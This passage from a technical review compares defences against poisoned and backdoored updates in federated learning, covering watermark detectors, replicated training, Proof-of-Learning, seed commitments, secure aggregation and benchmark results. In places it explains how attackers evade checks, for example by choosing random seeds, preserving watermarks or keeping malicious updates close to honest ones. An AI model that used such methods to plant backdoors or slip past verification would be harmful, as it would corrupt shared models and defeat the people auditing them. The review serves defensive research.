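|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, BackdoorIndicator | 97.5 / 23.0 | 94.0 / 26.1 | 93.0 / 31.0 |
| CIFAR-10, Coward | 99.0 / 3.9 | 99.0 / 9.2 | 99.0 / 9.6 |
| CIFAR-100, BackdoorIndicator | 95.0 / 47.0 | 81.0 / 47.8 | 76.0 / 43.6 |
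| CIFAR-100, Coward | 98.0 / 2.9 | 100.0 / 4.3 | 98.0 / 8.6 |
| EMNIST, BackdoorIndicator | 99.0 / 57.8 | 96.0 / 52.7 | 96.0 / 45.6 |
| EMNIST, Coward | 98.0 / 1.6 | 98.0 / 1.6 | 98.0 / 8.3 |

Coward's true-positive rate barely changes with α, unlike those of MultiKrum and FLAME, but its false-positive rate rises two- to fivefold as α falls from 0.9 to 0.3. Li and colleagues explain that an honest client's model may lose the watermark when the client's data is very skewed, which makes the client look malicious. At α = 0.3 on CIFAR-10, with one attacker among ten clients, only about half of the clients that Coward flagged were malicious. BackdoorIndicator's false-positive rate on EMNIST fell as the skew increased, so label skew can't be the main cause of its false alarms.

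In a separate test on CIFAR-10, raising the threshold from 1% to 20% increased the false-positive rate from 1.3% to 13.9%, while the true-positive rate stayed at 98% or above. Longer local training and the extra randomness from small minibatches or dropout might also erase more of the watermark. The main tests used two passes over the data for honest training and varied only α, so they can't separate these effects from that of unusual data.

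Coward tests for backdoors, so it may miss an attacker that only wants to lower accuracy, which need not erase the watermark. In its weakest result against several attackers, 70% of clients were malicious and planted unrelated backdoors. Coward caught 86.2% of the malicious clients and flagged 14.6% of the honest ones. When a malicious client tried to preserve the watermark, the true-positive rate fell to 62.5% in the worst case, but the attack also weakened, succeeding only 22.9% of the time. Planting the watermark may slightly reduce accuracy, which on CIFAR-10 was 1.1 to 1.6 points lower with Coward than with MultiKrum.

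Li and colleagues seem to count attack success differently from Lyu and colleagues. In the Coward tests, successful defences left an attack success rate of about 10% on datasets with ten classes and 1% on CIFAR-100. A perfect model would produce those rates if the test included images that already belonged to the attacker's target class. A defence that leaves a 10% rate in one paper may therefore be as good as one that leaves 0% in another.

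### What each signal requires

The systems differ in what they need from the server and the clients.

| Signal | Clean data | Regular participation | Extra computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size and direction (GShield) | None, but the first rounds must be free of attackers | No | The server compares last-layer gradients |
| Model behaviour (GeminiGuard, FedNIA) | 50 examples for GeminiGuard, none for FedNIA | No | The server runs every client's model, and FedNIA also trains an autoencoder |
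| Consistency over time (MUD-HoG, loss trends) | None | Yes | Very little for loss trends; MUD-HoG stores several updates per client |
| Trusted reference (FLTrust, FL-OA) | A root dataset, held by the server or an auditor | Not for FLTrust, but FL-OA's corrections go out of date | One extra training run per round; FL-OA also needs two gradients per local step |
| Planted test (Coward) | Only images unrelated to the task | No | The server trains briefly before each round and tests every model |

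The clean data need not match the task exactly. When Lyu and colleagues replaced GeminiGuard's CIFAR-10 examples with CIFAR-100 images, attack success stayed below 1% on every split. Coward also worked when other photographs or random noise replaced the EMNIST images, although on CIFAR-10 random noise raised its false-positive rate from 7.3% to 12.7%.

Detection adds a modest amount of computation in the published tests. GShield took 0.36 seconds per round on Fashion-MNIST, compared with 1.86 for FLAME and 0.02 for the trimmed mean. GeminiGuard took about three times as long as plain averaging on CIFAR-10 with IID data.

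The need for access to individual updates may be a bigger obstacle. Some federations use secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that lets the server learn only the sum of the updates, but every system in the table has to treat clients' updates separately. The loss-trend method comes closest to working without individual updates, because the server can compute the scores from one reported number per client. But the server still has to give flagged clients a lower weight, and Bhaskar and colleagues leave combining the method with secure aggregation to future work. FL-OA exposes updates further by also showing each client's update to a second organisation.

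## Repeating a client's training to check its update

A server can also check a client's update by having someone repeat the training from the same shared model on the same data, then comparing the two results. An honest client with rare data passes no matter how unusual its update looks, because the repeat run uses the same data.

How closely the results should match depends on the random draws. A computer makes these with a generator, an algorithm that turns a starting number (the seed) into a sequence that looks random. Two runs with the same seed should draw the same minibatches and dropout masks. The table gives the mean squared distance between two honest results, leaving out the learning rate and using the second section's invented figures, $\zeta^2 = 1$ and $\sigma^2 = 1.5$.

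| What the server compares | One local step | 100 local steps |
|---|---|---|
| Two clients, $2(K^2\zeta^2 + K\sigma^2)$ | 5 | 20,300 |
| Two runs on one client's data with different seeds, $2K\sigma^2$ | 3 | 300 |
| Two runs with the same data and seeds | Numerical variation only | Numerical variation only |

Repeating the data alone therefore helps most after long local training. The numerical variation in the last row comes from hardware and software that round numbers differently.

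In the first section's toy round, client A sent +4.25. Its honest update could range from +3.25 to +4.25, depending on the order in which it drew its examples. A verifier that knows the order can expect exactly +4.25, but one that doesn't has to accept any value in that range.

### Replicated training with different seeds

Jia, Wyllie and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training*, tested reruns that used the same data but different random seeds. They consider a customer who pays cloud providers to train a model and worries that one of them will plant a backdoor. The customer is like a federated server and the providers are like its clients, except that every provider receives the same dataset.

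One provider, called the primary, does the whole training in sub-runs of $k$ steps. For some sub-runs, the customer also sends the starting weights to the other providers, then measures the distance between every pair of returned models. With 16 providers, eight of them honest, there are 120 distances, 28 of which are between two honest models. Those 28 should be similar, while the rest should vary widely if malicious providers plant different backdoors. The customer sorts all the distances, takes the 28 consecutive ones with the smallest variance, and tests whether seven of the primary's distances could come from the same distribution. To choose the numbers 28 and seven, the customer needs to know the minimum share of providers that are honest.

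The distance measure, Zest, compares models' outputs rather than their weights. It hides random parts of some reference images and records how each model classifies the results. For each image, it then fits a linear model to those classifications to estimate how much each part matters. The distance between two models depends on the angle between their lists of estimates. Distance between weights was less reliable because a malicious provider could train with a very small learning rate, which kept its weights close to the starting weights and therefore to everyone else's.

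In 15 experiments with 16 providers each, the method caught all 120 malicious providers and wrongly flagged one of the 120 honest ones. That false-positive rate of 0.8% is close to the 1% expected from the test's significance level. Most of these experiments used image classifiers halfway through training, with sub-runs of about five passes over the data.

Accuracy stayed above 95% as long as about six providers were honest, which is 75% of eight providers but only 27% of 22. This minimum exists because the statistical test can't produce a low enough p-value from only a few distances. With three honest providers among five, the test compares two distances with three others, so the p-value can't fall below 0.2 even if the two groups don't overlap. With four honest providers, the lowest possible p-value is 0.024, still too high to flag anyone at the 1% level. For small groups, Jia and colleagues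 replaced the test with a rule based on the median absolute deviation. The rule made no errors with five or more providers, but they chose its cutoff using the same results.

Short sub-runs and small learning rates should keep honest results close together. In the toy round, processing client A's minibatches in the two orders gives updates that differ by $4\eta^2$. At $\eta = 0.5$ the difference is 1, or 27% of A's average update, but at $\eta = 0.1$ it is 0.04, or 4%. In the experiments, raising the learning rate from 0.01 to 0.1 spread the honest models so widely that the method could no longer identify their cluster. Distances between honest models changed little between 400 and 4,000 steps, so sub-run length mattered less than expected.

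The method was much less accurate at the start of training, at 74.0%. A model with random weights can move in very different directions depending on its first few minibatches, so honest results differ more. Jia and colleagues consider this a minor problem because later training tends to erase an early backdoor. The problem may matter more in a federation, where a malicious client can return in later rounds and the server may want to exclude that client from the beginning.

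Replication also takes a lot of compute. Repeating a tenth of the training on 15 other providers adds 1.5 times the compute of the original run and gives only a 10% chance of checking any particular step. The larger obstacle for federated learning is that replication requires a shared dataset. If a server sent client A's task to clients B and C, they would train on their own data, and their results would still contain the between-client differences that the rerun was meant to remove.

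### Proof-of-Learning and its tolerance

A verifier can instead repeat selected parts of one party's training from a log. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, proposed that the trainer record its weights every $k$ steps, the examples in each minibatch, the training settings and a hash of the data. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if the data change. The verifier loads the recorded weights $W_t$, repeats the next $k$ steps to get $W'_{t+k}$, and accepts the segment if

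$$d(W'_{t+k}, W_{t+k}) \le \delta.$$

The distance on the left is the reproduction error. The tolerance $\delta$ has to exceed the largest error that hardware causes when the client trains honestly, but stay well below the distance between two independently trained models. To save work, the verifier checks only the segments with the largest weight changes in each pass over the data.

The next table shows the reproduction error for a small image network on CIFAR-10, as a share of the distance between two independently trained models. The repeated runs used the same starting weights and minibatches.

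| Part repeated | Reproduction error |
|---|---|
| One step | 0.001 |
| The whole run, 78,000 steps | 0.955 |
| The whole run, with the software's deterministic operations switched on | 0.569 |

Rounding differences had grown until the repeated model was almost as far from the original as an unrelated one. Deterministic operations reduced this difference but slowed training and lowered accuracy by more than one percentage point. With a larger network, they didn't reduce the difference. Logging the weights about once per pass over the data worked better on CIFAR-10. This suits federated learning, where local training often lasts only a few passes and the server already has the weights from the start and end of each round.

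The tolerance later proved to be a weakness. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) points out that different sets of weights can fall within the threshold, because the check reduces a comparison of many weights to one number. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) showed that invalid logs could pass because the tolerance was imprecise, and that the largest weight changes were not a representative sample of the training. In a federation, a loose tolerance would also allow the small, steady bias described in the third section.

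### Making different processors agree

The verifier needs a tolerance because honest reruns usually don't match exactly. Computers round after each addition, so the order of a sum affects the result. With three significant digits, for example, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101. Graphics processors (GPUs) split long sums among thousands of parallel threads, and different GPU types split them differently.

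Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, removed these differences by having both parties compute each layer in 64-bit precision and round the result to 32 bits. Rounding removes most small errors. Occasionally a value lies so close to a rounding boundary that one GPU rounds it up and another rounds it down, so the trainer logs which way it rounded values near boundaries and the auditor rounds them the same way.

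With this method, reruns matched exactly on three types of GPU, both for an image network with 23 million weights and for GPT-2, a language model with 117 million. The parties can then compare hashes instead of weights. If the final hashes differ, a binary search finds the first disputed step in about ten comparisons for 1,000 steps. A judge then has to repeat only that part of the training.

The trainer took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as usual, and the auditor took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long. The logs may be a bigger problem for federated clients. They took up 96 megabytes per training step for the image network, slightly more than the network's 32-bit weights, so a client that takes 100 local steps would have to store almost 10 gigabytes. The auditor used only 20 to 25 of the logged choices per step, and with somewhat coarser rounding it needed none in these tests.

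Srivastava and colleagues also found that changing the order of the data moved the final weights by 133.2 on average, while changing the GPU moved them by 1.1. The small effect of the GPU seems to conflict with the reproduction error of 0.955 in Proof-of-Learning, where hardware noise alone had almost the same effect as independent training. Differences in software settings and length of training may explain the discrepancy, since rounding errors grow with every step. Neither experiment used federated clients, so the right tolerance for a round of local training is still an open question.

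### What the seed has to cover

A client commits to its training by sending the server a hash of every input that determines the result, including the seed. The client can't change any of these inputs later without changing the hash.

To fix the data order, the commitment must cover the dataset as a numbered list, because the random number generator picks examples by position and rearranging the list would change which examples it picks. The commitment must also fix the minibatch size and the number of passes over the data.

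The random choices made in augmentation, which crops, flips or recolours images during training, must also be reproducible. Software that prepares images in several parallel processes may give each process its own random number generator, so changing the number of processes can change the result.

Dropout masks can differ even when two computers use the same seed. Srivastava and colleagues found that PyTorch gave identical random values on five GPU types for requests of up to 40,960 values. At 40,961, one type produced different values, and at 69,633 a second type did. A layer with 1,000 units and a minibatch of 64 needs 64,000 mask values, enough to cause a mismatch. Srivastava and colleagues solved the problem by drawing large masks in smaller pieces. A commitment should therefore specify the seed, the generator, and how the software uses the generator.

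The initial state includes more than the shared model. A client that uses momentum keeps a running average from earlier rounds, and some of the methods in the fifth section also store old gradients or corrections. If the commitment leaves these out, an honest client may fail the check, or a malicious one may invent values for them that explain its update.

Noise added for differential privacy needs separate treatment, because a verifier that knows the random seed can regenerate the noise and subtract it from the update, which removes the privacy protection.

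### Why the client must not choose its seed

If client A can choose its seed, it can try all the orders of its examples and always send +4.25, although its average honest update is +3.75. Each time, this moves the shared model by an extra 0.2, and a rerun of the training would still match the update. More generally, if an update's random noise in some direction follows a normal distribution, the best of 100 seeds pushes the update an average of 2.5 standard deviations in that direction.

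An attacker who controls the randomness in training can do harm even when the data is genuine and every calculation is correct. *One RNG to Rule Them All* (Prabhu, Gan and Ghodsi, 2026) reviews studies in which attackers slowed training or planted backdoors by controlling the order of minibatches, and made a model neglect certain classes by controlling dropout masks.

Several systems take the choice away from the trainer. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023) computes the seed from the dataset, and *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (2024) gives the trainer a seed that it can't predict. A seed based only on the data isn't quite enough for federated learning, because a client could make a trivial change to its dataset and get a new seed. The server can prevent this by collecting the commitments first and then publishing a fresh random value $r_t$. Client $i$'s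 seed for round $t$ would be

$$s_{i,t} = \mathrm{Hash}(c_i, r_t, i, t),$$

where $c_i$ is the client's commitment. The client's identity and the round number stop it from reusing another client's work or its own earlier work. If clients don't trust the server either, $r_t$ can come from a public source of randomness.

*zkUnlearner* (2025) makes a similar argument for sampling minibatches with public randomness, which leaves a trainer far fewer ways to make a false record look plausible. A client with 500 examples can form about $10^{69}$ different minibatches of 50, but only ten of them occur in each pass once a public seed fixes the order.

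The server should also choose which training to check only after the client has committed its results, because a client that knows which parts will be checked needs to be honest only in those. *SciCheck* (2026), a system that reruns random segments of a training run, depends on this condition, although its experiments drew the segments at the start. If the draws are secret and the server checks 5% of a client's rounds, it would have a 64% chance of catching a client that always submits false results within 20 rounds and a 99% chance within 100, but it would usually miss a client that joins for only one round.

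### Checking private data

Even occasional reruns can reveal most of a client's data to the server, which largely defeats the purpose of leaving the data with the client. In Proof-of-Learning, a trainer with private data may publish only hashes of its examples and hand over the examples themselves when the verifier asks for them. If the verifier checks a random tenth of the examples in each pass, it sees about 41% of them after five passes and 88% after 20.

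Secure hardware lets the data stay on the client's device. A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a processor that can sign a report about what a program did. Zhang, Jin and colleagues designed Sentinel, which uses this hardware, because non-IID data cause false positives in detectors that compare updates (*Enabling Trustworthy Federated Learning via Remote Attestation for Mitigating Byzantine Threats*, 2025). The protected part records which instructions the training program follows and how it uses the data, weights and gradients. It signs this record with a new number from the server, so the client can't reuse an old report. The server accepts an update only if the record matches the expected training procedure.

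Sentinel doesn't need a rerun or a tolerance, and it doesn't penalize honest clients for having unusual data. Zhang and colleagues ran the prototype on Raspberry Pi computers and describe its overhead as low. Casella (2025), in *A performance analysis of VM-based Trusted Execution Environments for Confidential Federated Learning*, measured a different approach, which protects a whole virtual machine, and found that training took at most 1.5 times as long. The overhead seems acceptable, but both approaches require suitable hardware on every client and trust in its manufacturer. Srivastava and colleagues warn that extracting the signing key from even one GPU can destroy the guarantee.

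With a zero-knowledge proof, a client can show mathematically, without trusted hardware, that its update follows from the committed data and the agreed procedure, while keeping the data private. The main problem is how long the proof takes to produce. Srivastava and colleagues cite a 2024 system that needs 22 minutes for one training step on 16 images, with a network of 10 million weights. At that speed, a client with 500 images would need nearly 12 hours to prove a single pass. Rerunning a step took Srivastava and colleagues about six seconds.

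Newer methods are still too demanding for phones. In *Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization* (2025), training a simple classifier to recognise the digit 0 took under 20 seconds, but verifying the training took hours. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) covers language models with up to 13 billion weights, but it estimates the resources needed by adding up measurements of individual operations on artificial inputs. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) aims for proofs below 250 kilobytes per step, small enough for federated clients to send.

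Some federated systems prove a simpler computation than training. In *ZK-HybridFL* (2026), each client proves how a model performs on ten private examples, which takes about 44 seconds on a GPU for one small network. A good result on ten examples chosen by the client doesn't show how the client trained, and a model with a backdoor could pass. In *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (Lesaignoux and Mármol Campos, 2026), the server proves that it excluded outliers and combined the remaining updates correctly. This proof takes minutes and, like CustodianFL's, protects clients against a dishonest server but doesn't help the server identify dishonest clients.

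### Correct training on false data

Reruns, secure hardware and training proofs can all show that a client trained as instructed, but not that its data are genuine. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (2024), which uses zero-knowledge proofs and fixes the data order with a hash, acknowledges that its system does not prevent data poisoning. Under some conditions, data poisoning can do everything that made-up updates can, as explained in the third section.

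The limitation does not apply if the verifier has its own trusted copy of the data. *SciCheck* reruns training on a dataset that the parties agreed on in advance, so a trainer that changes the labels gets a different result and fails the check. Federated learning has no such dataset, because the server never sees the clients' data.

A commitment still restricts a data poisoner. The client has to choose its false examples before it learns the seed, and if it may not replace them later, it can't tailor them to each new version of the model. The server can also require a proof that the committed values lie in a plausible range. In the third section's example, such a range limited client C to sending +5 instead of +42. But false examples inside the range would pass both the proof and a rerun.

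## Benchmarks and conditions in deployed systems

Most of the results in the preceding sections come from researchers who were proposing a defence and chose the attacks, data and rival methods themselves. In *SoK*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) instead ran 17 existing defences against 15 attacks in one framework. They tested every pair on MNIST and CIFAR-10, with IID and non-IID data (a Dirichlet split with α = 0.5) and two kinds of training round, for a total of 2,040 combinations. In one kind of round, each client sends a single minibatch gradient. In the other, it trains for several steps before sending its update.

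The table gives the shared model's accuracy in per cent, averaged over eight model-poisoning attacks, first with IID and then with non-IID data. DnC (2021) looks for outliers along the direction in which updates differ most. Norm clipping shortens any update longer than a set length.

| Defence | MNIST, one gradient | CIFAR-10, one gradient | CIFAR-10, several steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 71.2 → 47.0 | 57.4 → 51.1 | 63.5 → 56.8 |
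| Krum | 70.4 → 45.5 | 65.8 → 43.9 | 73.7 → 57.5 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 91.9 → 52.3 | 71.4 → 61.0 | 71.7 → 71.0 |
| Geometric median | 66.2 → 45.3 | 66.7 → 63.4 | 67.6 → 69.6 |
| Norm clipping | 82.6 → 61.8 | 65.8 → 63.5 | 64.9 → 67.6 |
| DnC | 95.1 → 66.1 | 75.2 → 52.3 | 76.5 → 75.4 |
| FLAME | 94.4 → 55.0 | 74.6 → 51.7 | 75.3 → 68.0 |
| FLTrust | 95.4 → 88.3 | 75.4 → 69.3 | 72.7 → 70.8 |

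FLTrust was the only defence that lost less than ten points in all three columns, but it had an advantage because the server's clean data followed the same distribution as the clients' data. FLAME and the coordinate-wise median were among the best defences on IID digits, and each lost about 40 points when the data became non-IID. Without an attack, the same change lowered average accuracy on digits only from 96.9% to 93.7%, so the uneven data alone can't explain those losses. On CIFAR-10 with single gradients, however, average accuracy without an attack fell from 74.7% to 63.0%, so about half of FLAME's loss there may be unrelated to the attack.

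When clients trained for several steps on CIFAR-10, most defences performed almost as well with non-IID data as with IID data. The geometric median and norm clipping did slightly better with non-IID data, so the paper's claim that every defence performs better with IID data isn't true of every setting.

The MinMax and MinSum attacks show most directly how variation among honest updates helps an attacker. They keep a malicious update about as close to the honest updates as those are to one another. On IID digits with single gradients, accuracy under these attacks averaged 87–88% across the defences. With non-IID data it fell to 26–28%, because honest updates lie farther apart, which lets a malicious update differ more from them.

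Label flipping and backdoors gave different rankings of the defences, so a defence that does well against one kind of poisoning may do badly against another. On digits with single gradients, these attacks succeeded against MultiKrum 11.8% of the time with IID data and 44.4% with non-IID data, although under plain averaging the rate fell from 77.7% to 62.5%. On CIFAR-10, about 9% succeeded against MultiKrum on both splits, while nearly half succeeded against FLTrust.

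### Minibatch size

Tian, Zhang and colleagues, in *Defending against Data Poisoning Attacks*, varied the minibatch size from 16 to 1,024 examples. All 20 clients took part in every round, and up to eight of them flipped labels. On IID clothing images with one gradient per round, Krum, the median and the trimmed mean all became more effective as minibatches grew. With eight attackers relabelling coats as shirts, Krum at the largest minibatch size reduced the share of coats misclassified as shirts to 8.6%, compared with about 8.3% without attackers.

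Minibatch size mattered less when clients made two passes over their data before sending updates, and the arithmetic in the second section suggests why. Each client held 3,000 clothing images, so it processed 6,000 examples per round whether it took 376 steps on minibatches of 16 or six steps on minibatches of 1,024. With four attackers and results averaged over all sizes, the model misclassified 18.7% of coats as shirts under plain averaging, 13.4% under the median and 7.6% under Krum. Minibatch size could still matter with eight attackers, when Krum did worse than plain averaging at the three smallest sizes.

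Tian and colleagues tested non-IID data in a separate experiment without varying the minibatch size, so their results don't establish whether larger minibatches help when clients' data differ. In that experiment, without an attack, plain averaging reached 70.5% accuracy on a nearly even split of CIFAR-10, the median 68.3% and Krum 61.5%. When 90% of each class went to its own pair of clients, the figures fell to 59.0%, 56.6% and 32.5%. The median stayed about two points below plain averaging, while Krum's gap grew from 9 points to 26.5.

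Krum also failed on the nearly even split, where its accuracy with four attackers was 1.8%, far below the 10% expected from guessing. The attackers had replaced every label with a wrong one, so a model that learned from their data would almost always be wrong. Krum had probably selected a malicious client's update.

### What the simulations leave out

Neither study reports how many honest clients each defence excluded. Tian and colleagues warn that false positives can reduce accuracy on non-IID data. Their attack-free results show the total harm from each rule, but not which clients it excluded. Zhang and colleagues give attack-free accuracy only as an average over all defences.

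Tian and colleagues averaged their results over three runs. Zhang and colleagues don't mention repeated runs, so a small gap in their table, such as the one between 52.3% for the median and 55.0% for FLAME on non-IID digits, may be chance. Neither group reports using dropout, and the standard versions of the two networks in the larger benchmark don't include it. Their results therefore don't show how dropout noise affects a defence.

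Both studies also made their data uneven by dividing up labels, but real clients differ in other ways too. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have rarely tested defences on differences in features or data quality. Data divided naturally, by person or institution, isn't necessarily harder in every respect. When McMahan and colleagues treated each speaking role in Shakespeare's plays as a client, extra local training reduced communication more than it did when the text was split evenly, the opposite of their result on digits.

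*Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points out that clients also make different numbers of passes over their data, depending on how much data they hold and how fast their hardware is. An honest client that makes more passes may send an update with a larger norm, and a detector tuned in a simulation where every client does equal work could mistake that update for an attack.

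The number of clients also affects how much harm a detector does by excluding an honest one. A simulation with 20 clients in every round resembles a group of hospitals more than a population of phones. Among millions of phones, losing one client with rare data does little harm, because others with similar data will appear in later rounds. The harm is greater if the detector flags those clients too.

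Random client selection also limits attackers. Chen and colleagues consider a server that picks ten of 100 clients per round and an attack that needs at least four malicious clients in the same round. The attacker would have to control about 70 of the 100 clients to meet that requirement in 99% of rounds. But 99% is a demanding standard, and an attacker with only 20 clients would still have four or more selected in about 11% of rounds.

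### How many attackers to expect

Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) argue in *Back to the Drawing Board* that researchers assume far too many attackers. Google's phone keyboard, Gboard, had about a billion installations, so an attacker with 25% of its clients would control about 250 million devices. Two of the paper's four authors worked at Google, so it is close to an operator's own account, but its evidence comes from simulations rather than records of attacks.

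They tested much smaller shares under plain averaging. FEMNIST contains handwritten characters grouped by writer, and Purchase contains shopping records. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Dataset | No attack | Data poisoning, 0.1% of clients | Model poisoning, 0.01% of clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 83.4 | 81.4 | 73.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.6 | 85.1 | 82.9 |
| Purchase | 85.4 | 85.3 | 76.4 |

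Shejwalkar and colleagues conclude that even plain averaging is highly robust. Their data poisoning results support this, but under model poisoning, compromising one client in 10,000 was enough to lower accuracy by nine or ten percentage points on two of the datasets. At Gboard's scale, that would mean compromising 100,000 devices, which is hard but much easier than compromising 250 million.

Their case for simple defences is stronger. With existing robust rules and 1% of clients malicious, attacks usually reduced accuracy by less than one point. Norm bounding, which works like norm clipping, protected the model as well as more complicated rules did. Limiting how much data each client may contribute was also highly effective against data poisoning.

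Norm bounding also does little harm to honest clients with unusual data, because it shortens their updates without discarding them. In an attack-free test on non-IID CIFAR-10 with 1,000 clients, it matched plain averaging at 86.6% accuracy, while the median reached 84.2% and Krum 46.9%. If the limit is $\tau$ and the server weights clients equally, attackers who make up 1% of the clients in a round can shift the average by at most $0.01\tau$. Repeated shifts of that size in the same direction could still add up to $10\tau$ over 1,000 rounds if other updates didn't counteract them.

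Shejwalkar and colleagues found that data poisoning had no effect in groups of up to about 100 institutions, even under plain averaging. They consider model poisoning unlikely in such groups because contracts bind the members and professionals maintain their software. That argument applies better to deliberate attacks by outsiders than to a dishonest member or a hospital that mislabels its data by mistake.

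Later work by Chen and colleagues partly supports them. When the team re-ran established attacks under more practical conditions, the effects varied more between datasets and over time. Several attacks that had looked consistently strong lost their effect or visibly reduced the model's ordinary accuracy, which would make them easier to notice. The team recommends measuring an attack's stability and side effects as well as its success in the final round.

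Zhang and colleagues object that tests with few malicious clients leave the effect of larger groups unclear. *XFED* (2026) simulated 10,000 clients, with 1% taking part in each round, and reported strong attacks on plain averaging that became more effective as the malicious share rose from 1% to 30%. Plain averaging is therefore unsafe if attackers are common enough, even when the population is large and each client takes part only occasionally.

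An attacker might also add fake clients instead of taking over real devices. *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* (2025) assumes one fake client for every five genuine ones. For a service with a billion users, that would mean 200 million fake clients, which seems no more realistic than 250 million hacked phones. In a small federation with open registration, the same ratio might require only a few dozen. The number of attackers to expect therefore depends heavily on how the operator admits clients.

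Shejwalkar and colleagues also studied only untargeted attacks, so their figures don't show how many malicious clients would be needed to plant a backdoor.

### Secure aggregation

Most detectors need to see each client's update, which secure aggregation hides because an update can reveal the data behind it. Each pair of clients agrees on a random number, or mask. One client adds it and the other subtracts it, so the masks cancel in the total. As Ghodsi, Javaheripi and colleagues (2022) describe it in *zPROBE*, client $i$ sends

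$$v_i = u_i + \sum_{j>i} m_{i,j} - \sum_{j<i} m_{i,j} + r_i,$$

where $m_{i,j}$ is the mask it shares with client $j$, and $r_i$ is a further mask of its own that the server later removes from the total with other clients' help. The clients can also help the server remove the masks left over from a disconnected client.

The next table applies this to the toy round from the first section, leaving out $r_i$. Each client multiplies its update by its number of examples, then adds or subtracts the mask it shares with each of the other clients. The masks are 7 for A and B, −3 for A and C, and 10 for B and C.

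| Client | Weighted update | Masks | Number sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 17 | +7 − 3 | 21 |
| B | −1 | −7 + 10 | 2 |
| C | −8 | +3 − 10 | −15 |
| Total | 8 | 0 | 8 |

The server divides the total of 8 by the ten examples and gets the correct average of 0.8. If C uses a false update of +42, its weighted update is 84, and it sends 77 after masking. The total becomes 100 and the average 10. The server may notice that the model has got worse, but it can't learn anything about C from the 77, because real masks are random over a huge range.

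Under this protocol the server can't run Krum, compute a median of the updates, compare their directions or keep a history for each client. It can still test the combined model, and it can require clients to prove something about their hidden updates.

### Proofs about hidden updates

The simplest such proof shows that an update's norm, or length, is below a limit. According to *SLVR* (Choi, Rachuri and colleagues, 2025), most earlier systems that combine secure aggregation with zero-knowledge proofs support only simple checks like this. A norm limit suits non-IID data fairly well, because an honest client can shorten a long update before sending it and still pass.

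*EIFFeL* (Roy Chowdhury, Guo and colleagues, 2022) lets the server use any check it can write as a public formula. Clients verify one another's proofs under the server's supervision, and the protocol leaves out updates that fail. With 100 clients, 10% of them sending poisoned updates, it trained a digit classifier to the same accuracy as training without poisoning, at 2.4 seconds per round. But the protocol assumes that honest updates always pass. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues justify this by arguing that an honest client can test its own update first and has no incentive to join if the update fails. With non-IID data, the clients that stay out could be the ones whose examples the model most needs.

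The zPROBE system approximates a median of the clients' updates. The server divides clients into random groups, uses secure aggregation to learn each group's average, and takes the median of those averages in every coordinate. Each client then proves that its update lies within a set distance of that median, but only for a random sample of coordinates to save time.

Honest clients may fail this test for two reasons. First, the server can set the distance so that it accepts at most the share of clients it believes to be honest, so it also rejects some clients in a round without attackers. Second, a client has to pass in every sampled coordinate. If each honest value had a 1% chance of falling outside the limit and the coordinates were independent, about 40% of honest clients would fail a test of 51 coordinates. The limit therefore has to be much wider than for a test of one coordinate, particularly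 for clients with unusual data.

SLVR tests how well a client's update works on other clients' private examples. Several computers run the test jointly on encrypted pieces of the data, without revealing the examples or the update to any of them. To guard against $f$ malicious clients, the system picks $2f+1$ clients to supply the test data, so that most of them are honest. Choi and colleagues report up to 50% better results on CIFAR-10 than earlier systems against attackers who know the defence.

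Even when most of the clients supplying test data are honest, they may lack examples of the classes a client trained on. Suppose ten of 100 clients are malicious, so that 21 others supply test data for each client. If only two of the other 99 hold the same rare class as the client under test, a random selection of 21 will include neither about 62% of the time. The client's update could then score badly even though it improves the model on that class.

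In the feature table that Chen and colleagues compiled, only four of nine industrial platforms list secure aggregation. On the other five, the server may be able to inspect individual updates, which would reduce clients' privacy.

### Evidence from operators

Few platforms seem to offer the defences that researchers study. The same table lists a robust aggregation rule for three of 14 industrial and academic platforms, and all three include Krum, which did badly on non-IID data in the tests above. A feature list doesn't show which features operators switch on, and several of these platforms are for simulation only. Shejwalkar and colleagues wrote in 2021 that plain averaging was the only rule used in practical applications, citing Gboard, Apple's Siri and the Chinese bank WeBank among others.

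If operators don't score updates, they have no list of suspicious clients to investigate, so a lack of reported incidents is weak evidence that poisoning is rare. In tests by Shejwalkar and colleagues, data poisoning by 0.1% of clients lowered accuracy by two points or less, which an operator could easily attribute to a change in users' behaviour. A backdoor may not lower accuracy at all.

Suppose an operator thinks there is a 20% chance that someone has poisoned its model, and that its monitoring would detect one attack in ten. If the monitoring finds nothing, the operator should lower its estimate only to about 18%. If the monitoring would detect nine attacks in ten, finding nothing should lower the estimate to about 2%.

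Operators would also find it hard to confirm an attack they suspected. An unusual update may come from an honest client with rare data, and secure aggregation may hide which client sent it. Operators would probably need evidence from outside training, such as malicious software found on a phone or a hospital's own check of its labels.
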